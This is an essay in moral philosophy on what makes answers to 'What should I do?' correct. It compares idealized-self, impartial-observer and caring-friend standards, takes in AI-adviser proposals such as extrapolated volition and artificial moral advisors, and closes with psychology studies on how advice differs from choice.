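An impartial observer would know that these three people care about different things and would treat that as one more fact to take into account. Under the idealized-self standard, what they care about sets the weights. (The third person's answer leaves that person worse off, which matters when the question is about the asker's own good.)

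For the same reason, the adviser's own values don't affect what the asker should do. An adviser who thinks ambition is vulgar can't count that against a promotion unless the asker would agree if they knew more. The reason Lonnie shouldn't drink the milk depends only on his own stomach and his own wish to feel better.

The more idealized the self is, the less authority its desires may have over the person asking. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008) presents this as Loeb's challenge. A person's good seems to depend both on what that person desires and on the facts, including facts the person could never take in. Brandt handles the first point well because he asks how the actual person would respond to information available to them. Railton handles the second well, but he relies on the desires of a being with unlimited mental powers, and it is less clear why an ordinary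 person should feel bound by those desires.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, presses a related point with a case about David, who is miserable abroad and wants to turn on the radio, where there is only boring news. Unknown to him, there is a music festival near his apartment. Would David-Plus want him to want to go? That depends on whether music is good for David in itself, and Zhuang argues that Railton has no satisfactory way to explain this:

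- If nobody but David-Plus can tell, the account rests on an unexplained personal desire and risks going in a circle.
- If we can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, so it isn't independent of him as Railton's realism requires.
- If we can tell because David *would* love music once fully informed, that gives no reason to the actual David, who may feel nothing for it now.

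The first two points are weaker than the third. There could be a fact about what is good for David even if no outsider can discover it. And Railton accepts that a person's good depends on what the person is like; he denies only that it depends on what anyone believes about it. The third point is Loeb's serious challenge again. Railton can reply that A+ must consider how A would experience the festival, so if David would be bored all evening, he should stay at home. But if David would need years of listening before he could enjoy it, it is harder to say what A+ should want for him tonight.

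### Bad askers

The seller of the car with worn brakes is a harder case if he is callous. His idealized self knows that the brakes will probably fail and how to avoid getting caught, pictures the crash in detail, and still prefers the money. Under this standard, the correct answer to "Should I tell the buyer?" is no, and the extra information only helps him cheat. Nothing in the idealization rules this out. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, points out that on one reading of Brandt, any desire that survives cognitive psychotherapy is rational, regardless of why it survives.

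One reply is that full information improves people. Much cruelty depends on false beliefs about the victims or on a failure to picture what they go through, and an idealized self has neither. Full information would probably improve many askers, but a sadist might enjoy his plans more if he could picture them better. Piper also doubts that Brandt's procedure produces concern for others. She argues that the people in his theory who choose to live under a utilitarian moral code do so mainly because they are already benevolent, and that cognitive psychotherapy alone would not lead them to it.

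A better reply limits the standard to what is *non-morally* good for a person. Railton offers A+ as an account of this kind of good, and says that even a complete moral sceptic could accept it. He discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it benefits him. The knave can say "Yes, my attitude is unjust", add "But what is that to me?", and fully understand both remarks. In the same way, keeping quiet may be good for the seller and also wrong. Both Brandt and Railton gave separate accounts of moral rightness. Limiting the standard this way answers the objection, but the idealized self then no longer settles every "What should I do?".

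Someone who wants the idealized self to settle every such question can accept the result instead. On this view the seller has no reason of his own to warn the buyer, and an adviser who said he did would be saying something false. Railton reads Hume as conceding that we may be unable to show the knave that he has a reason to be just, while insisting that other people have reason to condemn him and protect themselves. An adviser could therefore work out what the seller's idealized self would want and still refuse to help. But this view implies that "Tell the buyer about the brakes" would be an incorrect answer, which few people would believe.

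Defenders could also add decency to the idealized self. That would remove the bad advice, but the seller could then fairly object that the idealized self was no longer him, and the answer would lose its authority over him.

### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a closely related standard to AI design. He wanted a very powerful AI to act on what people want at a deeper level, rather than on what they ask for. Before turning to humanity as a whole, he explained the idea with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. A helper who gives Fred box A and sees no problem has misunderstood what it means to help him.

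A person's extrapolated volition is what they would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. The first two conditions resemble Railton's, and the third adds the person's own wishes about their character. If the car seller is ashamed of being callous, his extrapolated volition may be to warn the buyer. The third condition changes nothing if he is content as he is, so it answers the bad-asker objection only for people who already want to be better.

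Yudkowsky also considered how far an extrapolation departs from the actual person. In the box example the distance is short, because Fred would agree as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. A long extrapolation might produce wishes that Fred could not understand even after an explanation. An AI that acted on those wishes would rely on the kind of judge whose authority Loeb questioned.

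Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson compared the one-person version with the philosophical literature in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013). "Ideal advisor" is a common name for a figure like A+. Norlin (1995) had phrased the standard as a question: "What would my fully informed self, my 'Ideal Advisor,' have me pursue?" One objection is that such an advisor would have to know from the inside what each of the asker's possible lives would be like. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes this ideal as a bird's-eye view that takes in all the points of view the person would have in those lives. She and David Sobel both doubted that one mind could hold such a view. For instance, someone who remembers a life of learning may be unable to appreciate a simple life as a person who had known nothing else would.

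Muehlhauser and Williamson suggested that an AI might avoid the problem by using Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. Several versions of the person, each with different knowledge, would have a say, so no single adviser would have to know everything. They thought this could work because they read Yudkowsky's proposal as a way of finding out what is valuable to someone, not an account of what makes it valuable. On that reading, a developer could use extrapolated volition as a method without accepting the idealized self as the standard.

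## Views that use both standards

Brandt and Railton used the idealized self to explain what is good for a person. Each gave a separate account of right action, in which other people's interests also count. Railton's "Facts and Values" sets moral value aside altogether. Firth was explaining what makes an act right, so it is too simple to treat his view as a rival to theirs. Someone could accept Firth's impartial observer as the standard for right action and still hold that whether milk is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want for him.

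### Brandt's moral code

Brandt (1963), in *Moral Philosophy and The Analysis of Language*, considered the objection that a theory of rational preference can identify what is prudent for people but not what their duty is. He replied that people choose not only their own actions but also which moral rules to support, and which ones they want to see in the law and in other people's consciences. A fully informed person can have rational preferences about these things as well.

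Brandt turned this reply into a definition in his 1979 book. As Rosati (2005) explains in *Brandt, R. B. (1910–1997)*, Brandt made right and wrong depend on the moral code that fully rational people would all tend to favour for a society where they expected to live out their lives. An act is wrong if that code would prohibit it. Fully rational people are those whose desires would survive cognitive psychotherapy.

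Suppose the asker with the two job offers wants to know whether it would be wrong to leave. For Brandt, the answer depends on which rule about ageing parents fully rational people would want in their society, not on the asker's own informed preference between the jobs. These people might choose no duty at all, a duty to stay whatever the sacrifice, or a duty to help parents who can't manage unless the sacrifice is very great. Brandt thought they would choose a code that broadly maximizes welfare once most adults accept it. He counted a rule's drawbacks against it, including the effort of teaching it, the guilt of people who break it and the loss of freedom. He also wanted the rules to be few, simple and confined to important matters. A moderate duty to parents would probably do well on this test, since most people grow old and many then need help. If so, leaving may be wrong even though the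 relief post would do more good in this case.

Brandt saw this as an advantage over the kind of utilitarianism that judges each act separately. That theory seems to permit murdering an aged parent if the murder would produce more welfare and nobody would find out. A code that allowed secret murders would not maximize welfare.

The code applies to everyone, but the people who choose it are not impartial, because they keep their own desires and know who they are. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt wanted to avoid the complaint that Rawls had built a liberal conception of justice into the conditions of choice. But without a veil, a fully informed person who is rich and healthy might support a code with few duties to the poor. If poor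 people would support a different code, there may be none that all fully rational people would support. Brandt's 1963 lecture separates the rules a rational person would want from those the person would want with "a normal degree of altruism". This distinction fits Piper's objection that such a code depends on the choosers' benevolence.

Brandt also recognised that the idealized self can give conflicting answers, because it might be rational for someone to do something forbidden by a rule he would rationally support. For example, the asker's fully informed self might prefer the post abroad and also support a rule that requires eldest children in this position to stay. Brandt called such conflicts an important problem for moral philosophy, but he gave the personal choice one advantage. Someone who knows his duty can still ask whether it is reasonable to do it, but he can't sensibly ask whether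 it is rational to do what he knows he would choose with all the relevant facts vividly in mind.

### Railton's social point of view

Railton began with what distinguishes moral evaluation from other kinds. It mainly concerns conduct that affects the interests of more than one person, it doesn't always favor the strongest party, and its criteria don't depend on who is speaking. He concluded that moral norms express what is rational from a "social point of view". On his account, an act is right to the extent that it comes close to what people would rationally approve if they had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone potentially affected.

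The idealized self supplies the interests that go into this judgment. These are objective interests, the ones a person's A+ would recognise, so Lonnie's need for clear liquids counts for more than his craving for milk. To compare two people's interests, Railton asks whether it would matter more to me to have the first person's interest satisfied if I were that person, or the second person's if I were the second. In the family case, the question is whether it would matter more to be the parent who keeps a daily visitor or the child who gets the post abroad. Railton assumes that fully informed people would give fairly similar and stable answers, which he admits is a rather strong assumption.

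If the made-up numbers measure objective interests, Railton could tell the asker that the post abroad would be best for them but that the relief post would be morally right. The relief post comes first when everyone's interests count equally, as it did for Campbell's benevolent observer. On Railton's theory, the right option is the one with the highest total, though he conceded that his historical evidence couldn't rule out a similar theory on which distribution also matters. That theory might favour staying, because the parents lose so much if the asker leaves.

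Railton's account of rightness is more impartial than Brandt's because it gives everyone's interests equal weight by definition and covers people outside the asker's society. The asker's attachments still count in one way. If being far from home would make the asker miserable, that misery goes into the total, but the asker's parents get no extra weight because of the relationship.

Railton accepted that what is rational for an individual may not be rational from the social point of view. He thought it could be true that he ought to be more generous even if generosity served none of his aims or interests. He compared this with logic. A man who has mixed up two old acquaintances may hold contradictory beliefs about one of them without noticing. Logically he ought not to hold both beliefs, but he may have no good reason to spend days searching his memory for the mistake. In the same way, the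 seller of the car with worn brakes morally ought to warn the buyer, whatever his own idealized self wants.

The seller can still ask, as Hume's knave did, why that should matter to him. Railton answers that people care a great deal about whether they can justify their conduct from more than a personal standpoint, and notes that many have died for religions and ideologies that claimed to offer such a justification. This may explain why morality matters to most people, but it doesn't give a seller who lacks that concern a reason to change his mind.

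Railton also suggested how a society might learn what is right. When an arrangement neglects a group's interests, discontent can build up even while everyone believes the arrangement is just, and the group may then force a change. His examples include the rebellions against feudal estates and the movements for the vote and collective bargaining. He did not expect steady progress, since plantation slavery in the New World began late in history and lasted for centuries. The process also works poorly for people who can't organise, such as children. Frail, isolated parents may be in a similar position, so the survival of a custom about their care is weak evidence that it is right.

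### Sidgwick's dualism

Railton described two points of view that can conflict, and Sidgwick had earlier worried that both might be rational. Sidgwick understood prudence as the principle that people should seek their own greatest happiness, and rational benevolence as the principle that they should regard everyone else's happiness as no less worth pursuing. His prudence is narrower than the idealized-self standard, because someone who cares deeply about strangers might, with full information, want to take the relief post even if it made them less happy.

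In the last chapter of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick argued that an egoist could be reasoned from prudence to benevolence if he claimed that his happiness was part of what is good from everyone's point of view, because other people's happiness would then have the same claim. But the egoist can hold only that his happiness is the rational end *for him*, and Sidgwick couldn't show that this was mistaken. He wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each person has a concern with their own life that they don't have with other people's.

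Sidgwick thought that even someone who accepts benevolence may consider it irrational to sacrifice their own happiness, and he held this view himself. To make morality completely rational, someone would have to show that prudence and benevolence never really conflict. In the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, he concluded that if nobody could show this, "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos" (quoted in *The Sanctions of Utilitarianism*).

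Under Sidgwick's view, the asker has good reason to take the post abroad for their own sake and good reason to take the relief post for everyone's sake, and no higher principle ranks the two. Skorupski notes in *Three Methods and a Dualism* that Sidgwick examined three methods of ethics, including intuitionism, which relies on moral rules that seem self-evident, but found only egoism and impartialism to be grounded in practical reason. Sidgwick thought careful reflection shows that ordinary moral rules are subordinate to benevolence, so a duty to parents would have to be justified by its contribution to general happiness rather than as a third principle.

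G. E. Moore denied that the conflict was real. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that if my happiness is good at all, it is good absolutely, and everyone has as much reason to promote it as I have. So my happiness can't be the sole good for me while yours is the sole good for you, as egoism claims. This removes the conflict, but only by rejecting the idea of what is good *for* a person, which the idealized-self standard is supposed to explain. But most people seem to understand how a job could be good for the person who takes it and bad for the family left behind.

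Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer instead try to undermine egoism's appeal. They think egoism's plausibility is poor evidence for it, because evolution would have made people care about themselves whether or not egoism was true. Andes replies in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that such arguments also threaten benevolence, and that they are irrelevant to the dualism. If he is right about benevolence, the debunking argument weakens both principles and can't be used to choose between them.

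### Would fully rational people agree?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith offers a way to keep a single standard. He holds that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. This resembles Railton's account of a person's good, but Smith's fully rational self also makes its desires as coherent and unified as possible, which may mean gaining some and losing others. Smith also thinks that when people talk about reasons, they assume convergence, meaning that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances.

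If everyone's fully rational selves would converge, the asker's would give the same advice as the brother's or the adviser's. The callous car seller's fully rational self would want him to warn the buyer if everyone else's would. But people wouldn't all have to choose the same career. Smith counts a person's tastes as part of the circumstances, so someone who likes wine may have a reason to go to a wine bar that a beer drinker lacks. Two people would get the same career advice only if they were alike in talents, tastes, offers, dependants and anything else that mattered.

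Convergence would not guarantee impartial advice about family either. Fully rational people might all agree that each person should put their own parents first, in which case the asker should probably stay. They might instead all agree that each person should do the most good overall, which favours the relief post. Only the second principle treats everyone's interests alike.

Smith also needs a way to tell which of a person's attitudes count as part of their circumstances. In the earlier example, three people with the same offers got three different answers because they cared differently about their parents and about strangers. If caring little about one's parents is a circumstance, like preferring beer, all three answers can be correct even if convergence holds. If full rationality would correct it, at least two of the three people are wrong about what they should do.

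Smith accepted that if fully rational people would not converge, there would be no reasons of the kind we suppose there are. "What should I do?" would then have no correct answer in his sense, even when the question was about a career. Fully rational people might also converge only on some questions, agreeing about the brakes but disagreeing about the parents. One could drop the demand for convergence and let each person's idealized self decide, but the callous seller would then be free to keep quiet.

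Brandt's 1963 lecture contains an argument for convergence on one point. He suggested that nobody who was fully informed would prefer a good merely because it came sooner. He argued that people want things for their qualities, and a date isn't a quality. Once someone sees vividly that the same self will enjoy the good whether it comes today or next week, the date alone can't affect the preference. People who prefer the earlier good find the later one hard to imagine, or forget that they will be the ones to enjoy it.

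This argument might persuade people to save for their old age, but it doesn't show that they should treat other people's interests like their own, because it depends on the same self receiving the benefit, whether now or later. The asker, the parents and the strangers are different people, and Sidgwick thought this difference was fundamental. So it is easier to believe that fully rational people would agree about prudence than about loyalty to parents.

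### An adviser that uses the asker's principles

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), Giubilini and Savulescu proposed software that would gather the relevant facts and advise each user which option best fits the user's own principles, whether or not fully rational people would accept those principles. For example, someone who cares about animals could ask it to find a restaurant that serves only meat from non-intensive farms. People often fail to live up to their principles because they lack time or information, and the software would make up for this.

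Giubilini and Savulescu describe the adviser as a "quasi-relativistic" version of Firth's observer. Like his observer, it has no emotions to distort its judgment, and it gives the same advice whenever the principles and facts are the same. But it does not need to know everything, because the user's principles determine which facts matter, and it is disinterested unless its user tells it to favour someone. A panel of moral experts could set basic filters, such as one that stops it from advising anyone to kill or steal.

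Suppose the asker with the two job offers uses this adviser and puts family first. It could proceed as follows:

1. It asks about cases, such as whether the asker would stay if a sibling could take over, or if many strangers would die without help. From the answers it works out that a loss to the asker's parents should count twice as much as the same loss to anyone else.
2. It checks this rule against the filters. Giving one's parents extra weight involves no killing or stealing, so the rule passes.
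3. It gathers the facts that the rule makes relevant, including the parents' health, the price of paid care and the good that the relief work would do.
4. It scores the options. The parents' loss of 8 now counts as 16, so the relief post scores −4 − 16 − 3 + 20 = −3 and the post abroad scores 10 − 16 − 3 = −9. Staying scores 0.
5. It tells the asker, "If your parents' losses count double, you ought to stay," and lists the relief post second.

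With equal weights, the relief post would have won. Staying wins once the parents' weight exceeds 1.625, so the asker's instruction determines the result. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that people who find the advice counterintuitive will reconsider their principles as well as their first reaction.

They say that an instruction to favour someone would not make the adviser's character less ideal. The adviser would just be doing a task that doesn't fit definitions of morality based on disinterest. But the impartial-observer standard requires disinterest. If the asker's brother entered the same facts and instructed the program to count everyone equally, its answer would be that his sibling should take the relief post. Firth's observer could not support both this answer and the one the asker received.

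A defender could restate the asker's rule without the word "my", as "Every grown child should count their own parents double." The program would then apply the same rule to any other user who accepted it, and it would be impartial in how it applied the rule. But the user would still decide how much each person's interests count, whereas no user decides this for Firth's observer.

The adviser also differs somewhat from the asker's idealized self, because it corrects mistakes about the facts but starts from principles the asker accepts now. Someone might put family first only because they have never vividly imagined how strangers live, and might change their mind if they did. Giubilini and Savulescu say the adviser could suggest other values and even become a persuader. They reject relativism and regard the relativistic version as a practical first step. So for them, following the asker's principles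 is a method that may not give the correct answer.

The filters are also the only firm protection for people who aren't using the program. If the car seller's only principle is to make money, a ban on advising theft or killing might not stop the program from telling him to keep quiet about the brakes.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that designers can't choose filters without favouring some moral theory. A filter against racial discrimination might block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses. A filter against all violence would give bad advice to someone who could stop an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu expected exceptions to their filters to be rare, but Liu and colleagues reply that moral values conflict every day. The objection is weaker against narrow filters on killing and stealing, but narrow filters leave more people unprotected.

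Liu and colleagues' main criticism is that people don't have a fixed set of principles to enter. Moral judgments change with experience and with how a case is described, and people are never free of bias and able to report their true values. An asker might put family first after a visit home, then count everyone equally after talking to a relief worker. Liu and colleagues think this flexibility helps people respond to new situations, and that an adviser able to follow it in every situation might as well count as artificial general intelligence. Current chatbots can at least revise their advice during a conversation. But being able to follow both changes of mind doesn't settle whether the asker should act on what they felt after the visit or after talking to the relief worker.

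Liu and colleagues also discuss an objection from the philosophers Lara and Deckers, who think the adviser leaves its user too passive, because the user only has to accept or reject the advice and may lose practice in moral judgment. Liu and colleagues partly agree, but point out that users can also ignore the advice or seek a second opinion, and compare such a user to Sartre's student. The comparison suits another part of the proposal, in which experts would prepare Catholic and utilitarian versions for people unsure which principles to apply. By picking a version, an asker might settle whether to stay with their parents before entering any facts about their parents.

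## Questions about the asker's own good, such as a choice of career

Suppose the asker with the two job offers now asks only the prudential question, "Which of these would be best for *me*?" They may still decide to stay for their parents' sake, but they want to know what they would give up by staying. In the made-up numbers, the post abroad is best for the asker (+10) and the relief post is worst (−4). A standard for prudential questions should pick out the post abroad and explain what makes it best for the asker.

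### What to ask the observer

Someone could ask an impartial observer three different things about this choice:

- Which outcome is best overall?
- Which act do you approve of?
- Which option is best for the asker?

The best outcome overall can be bad for the asker. Campbell's benevolent observer would choose the relief post, which is the asker's worst option.

An impartial observer's approval isn't a reliable guide to what is good for the asker. People often admire a sacrifice partly because the person gives up so much, so an observer could approve of an act that is terrible for the person who does it. The observer might also approve equally of nursing and accountancy for someone with no dependants, since both are respectable, even though one of them might bore that person for forty years.

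Only the last of the three questions is prudential, and the observer can't answer it without an account of what is good for the asker. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact about life abroad, including how interesting the work would be, how many evenings the asker would spend alone and which ambitions they would achieve. These facts alone don't rank the options. If only pleasure matters, the lonely evenings may count heavily, but if achievement matters too, the work may make up for them. Impartiality requires the observer to give the asker's good the same weight as anyone else's, but it doesn't settle what that good consists of. Two equally impartial observers could therefore disagree about whether the post abroad deserves its +10.

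Making the observer benevolent doesn't help. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that being benevolent toward someone means trying to promote their well-being, so an account of well-being that relies on a benevolent judge is circular. He makes the point about Railton's A+, but it applies to an impartial observer too.

Perhaps what is good for the asker is one of the facts that an omniscient observer knows. He would then always give the correct answer, but that fact would make the answer correct, and his reaction would only be evidence that it is.

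### The father and the insurance policy

The idealized self starts from the asker's own concerns, so it seems better suited than the impartial observer to questions about the asker's own good. But many people also care about others, and may still do so when fully informed, so the idealized self may not choose what is best for the asker.

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, turned this into an argument against theories that identify a person's self-interest with what they would most want to do if they had complete information. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

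1. An act of self-sacrifice is voluntary, the person knows what it involves, and it is worse for them than some alternative.
2. If the act is voluntary, it is what the person most wants to do.
3. If the person is also fully informed, it is what their informed self most wants.
4. On the theories in question, the act is therefore best for them, so it can't be a sacrifice.

A possible objection to the second step is that people sometimes act from duty when they would rather do something else. Overvold replies that he uses "want" to cover any motive, including the wish to do one's duty.

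Heathwood's example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons finish college and lead happy lives. The father would otherwise have had a long and satisfying life, with some spells of guilt that he would have overcome, and he knew all this when he decided. The theory implies that the early death was best for him, but almost anyone would say that he gave up a good life for his sons.

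The asker's case has the same structure. Suppose the asker is the first of the three people compared earlier, whose informed self counts the parents' losses at 1.5 times their size and prefers staying (0) to the post abroad (−3.5). If the parents' weight is *w* and the siblings' loss still counts at half, the post abroad scores 10 − 8*w* − 1.5, which is above zero only when *w* is below 1.0625. At a weight of 1 the informed self would choose the post abroad, and at 1.1 it would choose to stay. This small change in how much the asker cares about the parents reverses the verdict without changing what is good for the asker, since the post abroad would improve the asker's own life by 10 in both cases.

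The +10 describes how the asker's life would go as a whole, so it already includes any guilt about leaving the parents. If the asker would still choose to stay, that is because of the weight they give to the parents' own lives. The case would be different if guilt made a devoted child so miserable abroad that staying was better for them, because staying would then be no sacrifice. Heathwood says the same of someone who gives to charity and would otherwise suffer more from guilt than from losing the money.

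Overvold's argument persuaded many philosophers. Brandt, whose earlier theory was its main target, agreed that there must be "some desires that it is not in my self-interest to satisfy". The economist Amartya Sen had earlier criticized desire theories for "definitional egoism", because they make people self-interested by definition.

Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, but this doesn't clearly avoid the problem. An A+ who loves the parents may want A to want to stay. Shemmer argues that Railton doesn't say what criteria A+ should use when advising A. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn about John's goals but nothing about what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, if A+ wanted leisure for himself and hard work for A, we wouldn't conclude that hard work was good for A. A and A+ share a body and a history, but A+ must also want A's good *for A's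 sake*, and full information doesn't guarantee that.

### Which desires count?

Overvold's own solution was to exclude some desires. On his proposal, an act is in someone's self-interest if they would most want to do it when fully informed and moved only by rational desires for outcomes that logically require them to exist at the time. The father's desire to grow old counts, but his desire that his sons go to college doesn't, because they can go whether or not he is alive. If the parents' loneliness would make the asker unhappy, the asker's wish to avoid that unhappiness counts, but the wish that the parents not be lonely doesn't.

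This restriction makes self-sacrifice possible, but Heathwood objects that it excludes too many desires. If someone's greatest wish tonight is for their team to win, and it wins, the evening went well for them in that respect at least, even though the team could have won without them. The same is true of a parent's wish for a child's success. The restriction may also allow some desires it should exclude. The asker may want to be the one who looks after the parents, which requires the asker to exist. If that desire is strong enough, the proposal still implies that staying is best for the asker, however much they give up.

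Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that informed-desire theories have traditionally counted only some of a person's informed desires toward their good, partly to leave room for self-sacrifice. John Stuart Mill's test, for example, counts only what a person who knows both options well would prefer apart from any moral considerations. If the asker would stay only out of duty, the duty doesn't count, and the test favors the post abroad. The result is less clear if the asker would stay out of love, which isn't obviously a moral consideration. Sobel grants that philosophers have found it difficult to say exactly which desires should count. He finds it natural to think that a person's well-being provides only some of their reasons for action. On that view, the informed self's preference for staying may show what the asker has most reason to do without showing what is best for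 the asker.

Heathwood counts all of a person's desires but rejects ranking the lives they could lead by asking which one they prefer. On his theory, one life is better for a person than another if it contains a greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, counting the desires the person would have throughout that life. The father prefers the short life, but the long one could contain far more desire satisfaction, even though his wish to send his sons to college would go unmet, so he can knowingly choose the life that is worse for him.

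Heathwood thinks a person can foresee all that satisfaction vividly and still prefer the other life. He imagines a good Samaritan who can have either a life of decadence that satisfies all her desires while everyone else is miserable, or a life of toil that she will hate while everyone else flourishes. She knows the life of decadence would satisfy her more, but she chooses the life of toil.

Heathwood also considers a sacrifice that takes only one evening. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends but decides to help at a soup kitchen, and she stays there all night. One might object that she must want to be at the soup kitchen more, and so must get more satisfaction there. Heathwood replies that this measures the evening she missed by the desires she has at the soup kitchen, when at the disco she would have had new ones, such as wanting to keep dancing with a particular person. If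 she would instead have spent the whole night at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he thinks it is much less clear that she sacrificed anything. Similarly, an asker who stays at home may know about the friends and interests they would have abroad without feeling any pull toward them.

Heathwood has an independent argument for this method. A person might prefer to stay home when asked at thirty and prefer the career abroad when asked at sixty, but the overall value of a life can't depend on when someone judges it, just as its length can't.

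I think this is a good defence of the claim that welfare depends on desire, but it gives up the idealized-self standard for prudential questions, because what the asker's informed self now prefers no longer settles which option is best for them. It also brings back the problem of Sidgwick's contented pig, because Heathwood's theory counts the drinker's later desires in full. If those desires are strong and easily satisfied, the drinker's life may be the better one. Heathwood could answer that people sometimes care too little about their own future, so their present preferences shouldn't settle what is best for them. That is a fair point about someone who neglects their health, but it doesn't make the contented drinker's life look much better.

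### What would someone who cares about you want for you?

Stephen Darwall accepted the argument from self-sacrifice and proposed a different test in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002). On his view, something is good for a person if one should want it for them, for their own sake, insofar as one cares about them.

This fits both examples. Someone who loved the father might understand and even admire his decision, but wouldn't, for the father's own sake, want him to die. A friend thinking only of the asker's good would want the asker to take the post abroad, because the losses to the parents and siblings aren't part of how well the asker's own life goes. The friend could still respect a decision to stay. The test also works for people who have stopped caring about themselves. A severely depressed man may want nothing good for himself, however much he knows, but someone who cared about him would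 want him to recover.

Anyone can take the caring perspective, including the asker, just as anyone can take the impartial observer's. But the caring perspective doesn't weigh the asker's good against other people's. Like the idealized self's perspective, it concerns one particular person, though it doesn't include the asker's devotion to the parents.

The obvious objection is that caring about someone just *is* wanting what is good for them, which would make the account circular in the way Shemmer describes. Darwall answers that we can recognise sympathetic concern without first having the idea of welfare, for example in someone who rushes toward a child about to fall. This works for the child but is harder to apply to a father who pushes his daughter into law school. To decide whether he is acting out of concern or a wish for control, we would probably ask whether he is aiming at her good.

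People who care about someone may also want more for them than welfare. A mother may want her son to be honest, for his sake, even if he loses his job for it. The asker's friend might want the asker to be able to say, years later, that they did right by their parents. If wishes like these count, the friend might want the asker to stay. Darwall distinguishes care from respect, which responds to what people value and choose for themselves. This helps with some cases, but the mother's wish doesn't seem to be a matter of respect. A defender still has to say which of a caring person's wishes bear on welfare, which is much like having to decide which of the asker's own informed desires count.

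Finally, Darwall's account concerns what one *should* want for someone, because caring people can be wrong. Two friends who both care about the asker may recommend different jobs because one thinks only happiness matters in a life and the other thinks achievement matters more. Darwall's test is the right question for them to ask, but to answer it they also need a view about what makes a life good.

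### Choosing for oneself and advising someone else

Psychologists have compared the decisions people make for themselves with the advice they give others. *Differential weighting in choice versus advice* (Kray and Gonzalez, 1999) proposed that people spread their attention more evenly over the features of each option when choosing for themselves, but concentrate on the most important feature when advising others.

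An example with made-up scores shows why this could matter. Suppose one job scores 8 for interest and 4 for pay, and another scores 5 for interest and 9 for pay. Someone who gives the two equal weight prefers the second job, by 7 to 6. An adviser who agrees with them about every fact but gives interest a weight of 0.8 and pay 0.2 prefers the first, by 7.2 to 5.8.

In the first study, 138 people considered two hypothetical jobs that differed in two respects. Some chose for themselves, some advised a best friend and some advised an acquaintance. Those advising an acquaintance favoured the job that was better in the more important respect more often than those choosing for themselves did. The second study, with 62 people, compared an option that was relatively good in two respects with one that was relatively good in a single, socially important respect. The results again fitted the proposal.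 The third study used a pending university budget cut that would force some students to change their major. Among 170 students, those advising someone in another department recommended staying with the current major significantly more often than those deciding for themselves chose to stay.

Danziger, Montal and Barkan, in *Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice* (2012), found a related difference in six later studies: people were more idealistic when advising others than when choosing for themselves. In one study, 115 undergraduates considered two partners for an important assignment. Ben usually finished on time but didn't always make people comfortable giving their opinions, while Adam made people comfortable but didn't always finish on time. Adam was the more idealistic choice, and 76% recommended him to another student, but only 52.4% chose him for themselves. In another study, advisers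 became more pragmatic after the researchers asked them to consider what they would choose. The last two studies found the same difference in real decisions. These results support the general claim that advice differs from choice, but the study with Ben and Adam isn't a direct replication of the job experiment because it used a different task.

Advisers sometimes do at least as well as the people they advise. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) ran three experiments with 693 people in total to test whether people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. They measured wise reasoning by whether people recognised the limits of their knowledge, looked for compromise, considered other points of view and saw several ways the future might go.

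| Participants | Problem | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 104 students | A partner's infidelity, their own or a best friend's | Wiser about the friend: 0.49 against −0.51 on a combined score |
| 120 students | The same, with instructions to think in the first or third person | Wiser about the friend than about themselves in the first person; third-person thinking closed most of the gap |
| 469 adults aged 20–40 or 60–80 | Betrayal involving friends or family | The same pattern, but smaller; no difference between the age groups |

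The gap between self and other accounted for about 25% of the variance in the first experiment, 12% in the second and 5% in the third. Grossmann and Kross therefore replicated their result twice, once with a different problem and an older sample, but the effect shrank each time. Participants who thought about themselves in the third person used their own names and asked, for example, "Why is she feeling this way?" When Grossmann and Kross combined the last two experiments, they found no significant difference between these participants and those who thought about someone else. But the confidence interval ran from −0.98 to 1.28 standard deviations, so a substantial difference could remain.

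These experiments show that the position from which people consider a problem affects their conclusions. That makes them relevant to choosing a method, since an asker who is upset about leaving home might think more clearly by using their own name or imagining that a friend had the same two offers. But the experiments can't establish a standard of correctness, because they include no independent measure of which option was better for the person. Nobody knows whether Adam would have been the better partner for the students who chose Ben. Advisers may see what matters most, or they may overlook practical problems they won't have to live with.

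The measure of wise reasoning is also biased towards some answers. In the second experiment, people scored higher if they agreed that they should generally put the relationship before their own interests. The third experiment had a similar item about the well-being of others close to them. Someone who correctly concluded that leaving an unfaithful partner was best for them could therefore score lower. The items may capture part of what people mean by wisdom, but a high score doesn't show that someone has answered a prudential question correctly.

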